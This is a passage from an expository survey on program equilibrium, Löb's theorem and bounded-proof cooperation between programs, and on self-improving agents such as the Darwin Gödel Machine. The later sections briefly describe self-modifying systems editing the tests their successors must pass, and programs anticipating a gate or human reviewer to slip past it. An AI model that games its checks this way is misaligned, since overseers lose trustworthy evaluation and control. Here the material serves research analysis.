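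The players can also be programs that read each other's code before they choose. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates if and only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies of it cooperate, and neither author can gain by submitting a different program. But the program defects even against an opponent that differs only in a comment or in the programming language.

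A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove in T that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects, so its choice depends on what the opponent does rather than how the opponent is written. The outcome when two FairBots meet is not obvious, since each needs a proof that the other will cooperate before it will cooperate itself. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists a version of this question. All of them at first either answered that the programs would defect or gave an invalid argument that they would cooperate.

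Let a be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates" and b the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates". From their code, T proves

a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a.

If each program cooperated exactly when the other *in fact* did, they would be in the position of the truth-teller. Both could cooperate or both could defect, and nothing would settle which. With provability, we can reason in T:

1. Suppose "a and b" is provable.
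2. Then a is provable and b is provable.
3. Since b is provable, the first FairBot cooperates. Since a is provable, so does the second. So a and b.
4. So if "a and b" is provable, then a and b.

By Löb's theorem, T proves "a and b". Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it was searching for, and both cooperate. This cooperation result comes from a 2014 paper on robust cooperation by Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein, Herreshoff, LaVictoire and Yudkowsky. Levine (2026) calls it "deeply surprising" in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians.

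The two FairBots don't need to have the same code, as long as T can prove the two equivalences. If T proves only true claims about what programs do, FairBot is safe from exploitation, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. Levine mentions that programs can also achieve this by simulating their opponents instead of using proofs, and sometimes acting without a simulation so that they don't simulate each other forever.

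FairBot cooperates only if T proves that the other agent will cooperate, so it can't cooperate with an agent that does whatever T proves it will not do. If T proved that such an agent will cooperate, it would also prove that the agent will not defect, and the agent would then defect. T would have proved something false, which is impossible if T is sound. The rule that protected the agent with the two notes therefore also prevents a partner like FairBot, which reasons in the same theory, from cooperating with it.

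Suppose the two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their choices at the same time. Critch argues that no program can get 3 by defecting against FairBot, because FairBot has read the program's code and would have found no proof that it cooperates. It may seem that one of the FairBots could still have printed "defect" and got 3 instead of 2, since its printout can't affect the other's, but this ignores the connection between the proof and the choice. The bridge example also involved the question of what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently, but there the wrong answer came from reasoning from a proof.

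### Payor's lemma

A slightly different pair of agents can cooperate by a much shorter argument, which uses a lemma named after James Payor. It states that for any sentence x,

if T ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then T ⊢ x.

Löb's theorem assumes that T proves □x → x. Payor's lemma assumes instead that T proves □(□x → x) → x, meaning that x holds if T can prove □x → x. Given this assumption, T proves each of the following lines.

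1. x → (□x → x), by propositional logic, since x implies any conditional that ends in x.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), by D1 from line 4.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Now let E be the sentence "we both cooperate", and let each agent cooperate if T proves "if E is provable, then E". In other words, each agent wants a proof that a proof of their cooperation would be enough to make them cooperate. The agents' code then gives T the assumption of the lemma, with E for x:

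□(□E → E) → E.

This holds because if T proves □E → E, both agents cooperate, so E is true. By the lemma, T proves E. Since E implies □E → E, T proves that too, so both agents find the proof they need and cooperate.

For ordinary provability, these agents don't differ much from FairBot. By Löb's axiom, □(□E → E) implies □E, and the converse is trivial, so each agent cooperates if and only if T proves that both cooperate. The forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* describes Payor's cooperation condition as another formula for FairBot and asks whether all such formulas define the same program.

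Payor's lemma has the advantage that its proof uses neither the diagonal lemma nor D3, so it also applies to notions of proof or belief for which D3 fails. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes logics meant to help agents avoid the Löbian obstacle, and leaves open whether agents built on them would cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Payor's lemma would hold in any such logic whose □ obeys D1 and D2, though the agents' code would still have to satisfy the lemma's assumption.

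### When proofs have to be short

FairBot searches through infinitely many proofs, so if no suitable proof exists it never finishes. Critch's FairBotₖ searches only proofs of at most k symbols and defects if it finds none. Two copies of FairBotₖ still cooperate with each other when k is large enough, although it might seem that each would wait for the other until its search ran out and then defect.

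Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k symbols". Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem concerns a series of statements p(1), p(2), p(3) and so on. Suppose T proves, for all k at once,

if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k).

If f grows fast enough, T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For two copies of FairBotₖ, let p(k) be "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ" and let f(k) be k. The assumption follows from the program's code, so the two copies cooperate when k is large enough.

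"Fast enough" depends on two lengths. The first is the length of the number k, which is about log k symbols in binary. The second is the length of the proof that D3 provides: if a proof has n symbols, let e(n) be the number of symbols needed to prove in T that this proof exists. Critch assumed that T can express any computable function, that numbers can be written compactly in T, and that proofs may introduce abbreviations. He required f(k) to grow faster than e(n) when n is any fixed multiple of log k.

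The proof follows Löb's, but keeps track of lengths. Choose a function g(k) that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that f(k) outgrows e(g(k)). By the diagonal lemma, there is a formula ψ(k) equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". Now reason in T about large values of k:

1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. T can prove that this proof exists in about e(g(k)) symbols.
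2. Combining the two proofs with the definition of ψ gives a proof of p(k). Its length is about g(k) + e(g(k)) plus a multiple of log k, which is less than f(k).
3. By assumption, p(k) then holds. So if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k). But this is ψ(k) itself.
4. We have now proved ψ(k) for all large k at once, in some fixed number of symbols. To get a proof for one particular k, we only have to add a few lines that mention k, which costs about log k symbols. For large k, the result has fewer than g(k) symbols.
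5. So ψ(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) symbols, and by line 3, p(k) holds.

A single short proof covers all large k, so FairBotₖ doesn't wait endlessly. It doesn't need one proof about itself, another about that proof, and so on.

Critch also extended the result to programs with different code. Each program must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and its search limit must grow fast enough with the length of the other's code. Any two such programs cooperate if their limits are large enough.

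### What needed repair

In 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, found a gap in Critch's published proof. According to Levine, the model was checking an open problem about the theorem at the time and also proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis that July.

Levine calls the condition the theorem requires "internal domination". The name suggests that f must outgrow the lengths of the proofs involved, and that T must be able to *prove* that it does. Line 2 needs the second requirement because T has to prove there that the new proof is shorter than f(k).

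A small example shows that the 2016 version was false without such a condition. Let p(k) be the statement "no number up to k codes a proof of a contradiction in T". Let f(k) be k if p(k) is true, and 0 otherwise. If T is consistent, f(k) is always k, so it grows as fast as it does for the FairBots. T can also prove that the theorem's assumption holds for every k, because either p(k) is true, or f(k) is 0 and p(k) has no proof of at most 0 symbols. The 2016 theorem would then imply that T proves that p(k) holds for every large k, and so proves its own consistency, which a consistent T can't do by the second incompleteness theorem.

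This f resembles the condition in Herreshoff's series of theories, which holds for every number although PA can't prove this. The FairBots don't have this problem, because their f(k) is k, and PA can prove that k outgrows any fixed power of log k. The remaining step was to show, for an actual proof system, that e(n) is small enough and that the system can prove this.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues did this for PA with two added symbols for the actions "cooperate" and "defect", in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). Critch had expected e(n) to be roughly proportional to n in a practical system. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough because they apply it only to proofs that are very short compared with k. They then proved, with no unproved assumptions, the bounded theorem for f(k) = k and that two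 copies of FairBotₖ cooperate.

Language models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of code, but this does not make the result less trustworthy, because Lean has checked the whole argument. Readers still have to confirm that the definitions match the intended concepts. About 96,000 of the lines deal with the bound on e(n), the bounded counterpart of D3, which Payor's lemma does not need. Levine cites an earlier formalisation of a version of the theorem in a proof system made for the purpose.

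### The same argument in reverse

Löb's theorem tends to lead an agent to do whatever it does when it finds a proof, whether or not this is good for the agent. Duclaux and colleagues also study CupodBot, which defects if it proves that its opponent will defect and otherwise cooperates. Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other if k is large enough, even though cooperating by default makes it sound friendlier than FairBot. A proof that both will defect would make both defect, so by the bounded theorem they find such a proof.

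FairBotₖ looks for a proof that CupodBot will cooperate, while CupodBot, with the same limit k, looks for a proof that FairBotₖ will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other. In Duclaux and colleagues' system, the swap also turns any proof into another proof of the same length, so the two searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though FairBotₖ had proved that CupodBot would cooperate. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBotₖ defects and CupodBot cooperates. For that system, this settles a question that Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell left open in 2022.

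Another of their programs, DIMCID, repeats the mistake of the agent with the two notes. It defects if it proves "If I cooperate, my opponent will defect", and otherwise cooperates. The 2022 paper stated that DIMCID would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues show that it defects against every program once its search limit is large enough. Let d be the sentence "DIMCID defects":

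1. Suppose d is provable.
2. Then "If I cooperate, my opponent will defect" is provable too, because its first half is false.
3. So DIMCID defects. Hence if d is provable, then d.

By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, d is provable. The opponent's behaviour plays no part in the argument.

### How long are the proofs?

Nobody has calculated how large k must be before two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues prove that a threshold exists, but parts of their argument show that a proof exists without measuring its length. Their bound on e(n) doesn't help much when k is small. Even with every constant factor set to 1, the sixteenth power of log₂ k stays below k only once k exceeds about 10³². This limits what their argument can guarantee, but the shortest proof may be far shorter than their bound.

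Levine lists as an open problem how many symbols the shortest proof of φ might need, given a proof of □φ → φ with k symbols. He suggests starting with a weak theory and two particular programs, and running the search to find the smallest limit at which they cooperate. A large limit would matter in practice, since the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Duclaux and colleagues prove what the programs do because running the searches would be impractical.

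Some pairings are harder because one program has to prove that another program's search for a proof will fail. PrudentBot, from the 2014 paper, cooperates only if it proves that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. This lets it exploit programs that cooperate with everyone. If the opponent is FairBot, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot will find no proof that the defector cooperates. PA can't prove this, because an inconsistent PA would prove everything, and PA can't prove its own consistency. The unbounded PrudentBot therefore does this check in a stronger theory that includes Con(PA).

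If a bounded proof search fails, PA can prove that it fails by a finite check, but the proof may be longer than the search allows. Duclaux and colleagues show that this must sometimes happen, using a program that searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it will defect against a copy of itself. The program cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise. Any proof it found would be of something false, because the program would then cooperate. So the search fails and the program defects, which makes "I will defect" true but not provable in k symbols or fewer. If PA could always prove the search's failure within k symbols, it could also prove "I will defect" within that limit.

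The extra length such proofs need is related to a finite version of Gödel's second theorem. For each n, PA proves that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the shortest such proof has at least nᶜ symbols, for some fixed c above 0. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is still an open question whether about n symbols are enough. They determined the outcomes for 69 of the 78 pairings of their twelve programs. Each of the other nine outcomes depends on whether some search finds a true statement within its limit, and showing that it does would answer the question about n symbols.

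## Do the results matter for agents that are not theorem provers?

Most critics accept the theorems and ask why they should matter to a system that doesn't decide what to do by proving things. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not claim that the Löbian obstacle would stop anyone from building advanced AI, or that a real agent would look like their model.

In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project was considering a grant to MIRI and had twelve anonymous reviewers assess some of the institute's papers. One reviewer expected real agents to be "heuristic reasoners" that use logic when it helps, and doubted that this kind of problem was relevant to them. Soares replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that if a heuristic approximates a method that doesn't work, the heuristic probably won't work well either. He added that diagonalisation is not specific to systems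 based on logic.

Soares is right about diagonalisation. A program that does the opposite of what a predictor expects will defeat that predictor, whether the predictor uses proofs, statistics or guesswork. But not every reasoner has to have the proof-based parent's problem. A logical inductor assigns its liar-like sentence a probability near 0.8 and keeps working. If a heuristic approximates a method that handles self-reference well, Soares's argument gives us no reason to expect trouble.

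The procrastination paradox carries over more easily. As Fallenstein and Soares argued, it needs only an agent that trusts its future self enough, and an agent can think "I can leave this, because I will deal with it properly later" without any formal theory. However, an agent that learns from experience can avoid the paradox. After seeing itself put off pressing the button a thousand times, it can lose confidence that it ever will. The proof-based agent could make the same observations, but they would not affect its proof.

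Soares agreed with much of the criticism. Another reviewer thought that reflection was probably not a problem for probabilistic reasoners who judge their own reliability by the kinds of evidence people use. Soares found this plausible, since people "more-or-less trust themselves most of the time". He guessed that the real disagreement was about two questions, which Löb's theorem does not settle: how hard it would be to align smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research can influence which kind of AI comes first.

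### A proof for every change

An engineer might object that a program can require a safety proof for each change to its code. No program can determine the safety of every other program, but this program chooses its own changes, so it can stick to those that are easy to verify. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, record which groups might lead to which, and check that no path leads to a harmful group.

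Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parent agent already follows this policy. The engineer believes the policy is safe because a change with a safety proof is in fact safe. The program has to draw the same conclusion about a successor that will choose further changes for itself, and Löb's theorem prevents this. That difficulty is unrelated to safe changes that lack a proof. Neither the engineer nor the first version of the program can inspect the millionth version, so both have to rely on the general principle that each version approves only safe successors.

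Some changes don't require such trust. Suppose the program replaces a slow sorting routine with a faster one and can prove that its decisions will stay the same. This proof is enough if the program only has to show that changing is at least as good as not changing, because it doesn't have to show that either version is good. Fallenstein and Soares's agent can't use this argument because it compares each action with a fallback, such as doing nothing. The argument also doesn't help with a successor that is supposed to find better plans than the original program could, which is the usual reason for building one.

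One reviewer suggested that it would be easier to add a finite number of levels of trust, or to let the agent improve only certain components. Soares replied that his colleagues had tried the modular approach and quickly found that it didn't help. He granted that a finite number of levels helps "in a sense", but said that MIRI was studying the obstacle as a symptom of a gap in existing models of reasoning, not planning to run such agents with some large number of levels.

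The reviewer's first suggestion seems sound as engineering advice. An agent that started at level 10³⁰ and used up a billion levels a second would last about 32 trillion years. Its successors would still become weaker in principle, but the theorems they could no longer prove might never matter to their work.

### How reliable does self-trust have to be?

People judge their own reliability without proving it, so perhaps an AI could too. One reply is that ordinary judgement isn't reliable enough for an agent that changes itself many times. For example, a computer simulation of a person's brain might try to make itself more intelligent through a billion small changes while keeping its values. If the risks are independent, each change must have less than about a one in ten billion chance of damaging those values to keep the total risk below 10%. Careful human reasoning is far less reliable than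 this, and formal proof may be the only known method that could come close.

This argument assumes that the agent can't detect and reverse its mistakes. With backups and regular tests, it could tolerate a much higher rate of error. But damage to an agent's values is unusually hard to repair this way, because the damaged agent may no longer want its old values back. The argument also overstates the value of proof if the main risk is that the axioms describe the world wrongly.

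Experience with formal self-trust in real software is limited. One of the papers under review, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, implemented a form of it in HOL, an existing theorem prover. A reviewer pointed out that the paper used self-updating programs as its motivation but hadn't tried the method on one. Soares agreed and reported that a follow-on project was going slowly because HOL needed more development. He also wrote that building practical AI out of such theorem provers was "in no way the goal".

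### The Gödel machine and its Darwinian namesake

The Gödel machine in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* has axioms about its hardware, its own code and the utility function it should maximise. Part of its code systematically searches for proofs. As soon as this part proves that a rewrite is useful, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program. *2006* (2007), a short history of AI, notes that a rewrite may even destroy the proof searcher.

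Schmidhuber argues that every such rewrite is globally optimal. The machine must first prove that making the rewrite now is better than continuing to search for an alternative, so it can't make a small improvement if it can prove that waiting for a larger one would be better. The rewrite is therefore optimal relative to what the machine can prove.

*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) goes further and claims that if the machine has no provably useful rewrite, "humans will not find one either". This would be true if people could use only the machine's axioms, but designers can also use their belief that the machine's theory is sound, which the theory itself can't prove.

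No one has built a Gödel machine that improves itself in a realistic environment. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) take the view that, for most changes to an AI system, it is impossible in practice to prove that the change is beneficial. For example, giving a program a new testing tool might improve or worsen its performance, depending on how its language model was trained. Their system therefore tests each change instead of proving that it helps.

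The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model and some code that lets it run commands and edit files. Each round works as follows:

1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
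3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks and gets a score.
4. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, made the changes. The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which tests agents on fixing problems in existing software. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model stayed the same throughout, so the gains came from the code around it, such as better editing tools. The full system also did better than two other versions, one in which the original agent made all the changes and one that always built on the latest agent.

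A proof of improvement would cover every situation the axioms describe, whereas a test covers only the tasks in it. Zhang and colleagues also have to assume that agents with higher scores on programming tasks are better at improving themselves. Even if this is true, a high score doesn't show that a later version will keep a safety restriction the test never checks. The researchers therefore ran the experiments in an isolated environment under human supervision.

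The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise here because no agent has to conclude that its successor is safe. The agents can't change the program that selects parents and maintains the archive. Weaver suggested a similar restriction for his machine.

Other systems use a different measure of success or leave less of the program fixed. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley–Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two others, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. If a system can also change the test that its successors must pass, they may score well only because the test has become easier.

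### What can an automatic check guarantee?

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) use the word "gate" for any program that has to accept or reject proposed changes, such as a set of tests, a reward model or an automated reviewer. They ask whether a gate can always reach a decision, accept every real improvement and accept nothing else. Their main theorem is that no gate can do all three if the proposed programs can be arbitrary.

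The proof uses a very simple measure of quality. A program is good if it prints 1 when given the input 0, and bad if it prints anything else or never stops. Suppose the current program p is bad. By Kleene's recursion theorem, which does for programs what the diagonal lemma does for sentences, there is a program q that can use its own code in the following way:

1. q runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q.
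2. If the gate accepts, q prints 0. It is then bad, so the gate has accepted a change that is no improvement.
3. If the gate rejects, q prints 1. It is then good, so the gate has rejected a real improvement.

q is a liar in the form of a program. No contradiction follows, because the gate can simply be wrong. The argument doesn't depend on how the gate reaches its decision, so it applies to tests and statistical models as well as to proofs.

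Moser and colleagues show that the problem remains even if a program only has to find one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains any. Random decisions don't help either if the gate must be right with a probability of at least 2/3 in every case. Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists.

A gate can easily meet either demand alone, by rejecting everything or accepting everything. A Gödel machine accepts only improvements if its axioms are true, but it must miss infinitely many. A program could list all the changes that the machine's theory proves to be improvements. If the machine missed only finitely many, we could add those to the program, which would then list every improvement. But no program can do that, because it would have to recognise every program that never prints 1, including those that run forever.

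The theorem has little bearing on ordinary practice. As Moser and colleagues acknowledge, it is close to Rice's theorem, a classical result that no program can decide any nontrivial question about what arbitrary programs do. As a worst-case result, it doesn't rule out self-improvement or useful gates, and few engineers need a gate that accepts every improvement. The theorem also concerns a different problem from the Löbian obstacle, which would remain even if the parent were allowed to miss most improvements. The theorem would still hold if Artemov were right that PA can prove its own consistency.

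Moser and colleagues add that the theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a computer program. This is limited reassurance, because a proposed program that could predict the person's decision could still do the opposite of what that decision assumed.

With time limits, a gate can meet both demands. Suppose a program counts as good only if it prints 1 within T steps, and the gate has a finite list of proposals. The gate can run each one for T steps and check whether it prints 1. The liar program q no longer works, because running the gate takes more than T steps, so q would run out of time.

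But the gate is now reliable only about the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which every accepted change raises this score and lowers the true one. With ten tasks, it goes as follows:

| Version | Right in time | Right but too slow | Wrong | Time-limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
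| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each version solves one more task quickly but can no longer solve two tasks that take longer. None of the programs is trying to deceive the gate, and none refers to itself. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally retesting the versions with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. For someone building a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, this kind of loss is probably a more realistic warning than the liar program.

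### Agents that maximise expected utility

Demski and colleagues ask whether an agent that maximises expected utility would want to change how it decides, instead of asking for a proof that every action is safe. They credit Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, which suggested that results about such agents might be easier to get. Some related problems remain, since the agents that used the 2013 reflection principle failed in the button example.

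Many agents that maximise expected utility would want to rewrite themselves. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying would only lose the agent $10, so an ordinary agent refuses. Before the toss, however, being an agent that pays on heads is worth $45 on average, so the ordinary agent would want to rewrite itself to pay.

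Demski and colleagues therefore study updateless decision theory (UDT), proposed by Wei Dai in 2009. An updateless agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything, so it pays the $10 without rewriting itself. An agent using the earlier version, UDT 1.0, chooses an action for one observation at a time, while an agent using UDT 1.1 chooses a complete policy at once, with an action for every possible observation.

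The theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes that the world is "fair", meaning that an agent's success depends on its outward behaviour and not on how it produces that behaviour. Then for any policy that involves self-modification, another policy behaves the same way without it and does equally well, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes all the agent's actions in advance, so the agent never has to trust a later decision that it can't predict.

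UDT 1.0 does have to trust later decisions, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and otherwise nothing. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red now. It would prefer to press green and rewire itself to press green again if it had that option, so we have to assume that such situations don't arise.

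The main theorem states that, under five assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Suppose that tonight the agent could rewire itself to take an umbrella tomorrow if it sees rain. The proof runs as follows:

1. Rewiring itself is worth the same as only pretending to, given that it will take the umbrella anyway. This is a version of the fairness assumption.
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action tonight and any action in tomorrow's rain.
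3. The agent doesn't have to know what the best combination is. It expects to do at least as well if it knows only that tomorrow's action will belong to that combination. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "faith in joint argmax".
4. Tomorrow's part of the best combination is also the action that will look best in the rain on its own. This assumption rules out problems like the one with the buttons.
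5. The agent knows that it always takes the action that looks best, so it will take that one without any rewiring. An ordinary action tonight is therefore at least as good as rewiring.

The agent needs to know how it will decide but not what it will decide, as the Vingean principle requires. Under the fifth assumption, each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one observation and may not force another modification. This limit excludes the long chains of successors that caused trouble for the proof-based agents. Demski and colleagues expect they can relax the limit but probably can't remove it for agents that learn, because an agent cannot see all the consequences of a permanent change in finite time.

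The theorem also shows only that the agent doesn't *strictly* prefer to modify itself. If both options seem equally good, it may still modify itself, and the original button problem arose from such a tie. The theorem doesn't show that the agent is safe, since an agent with a harmful goal could be just as content to keep it.

Demski and colleagues consider faith in joint argmax too strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They are also uneasy about relying on an agent's original beliefs when it has limited time to think, because a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, so a commitment based on them might be bad.

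*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption. An agent that knows only that tomorrow's action will belong to the best combination may now expect to do worse than that combination by at most ε. The proof then shows that self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. The note also argues that if an agent faces the same choices repeatedly and learns how good they are, its average error over all rounds tends to zero.

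An agent's average error can tend to zero even if the errors never stop. For example, it could make a serious mistake on rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. This may not matter much when each round is a small bet, but if the agent is rewriting itself, a single bad rewrite could replace the agent that was supposed to learn from the mistake. The note also assumes, among other things, that the agent's choice after one observation gives it no information about its choice after another. These assumptions aren't needed if the agent has to explore its options, but then it may have to try the harmful ones.
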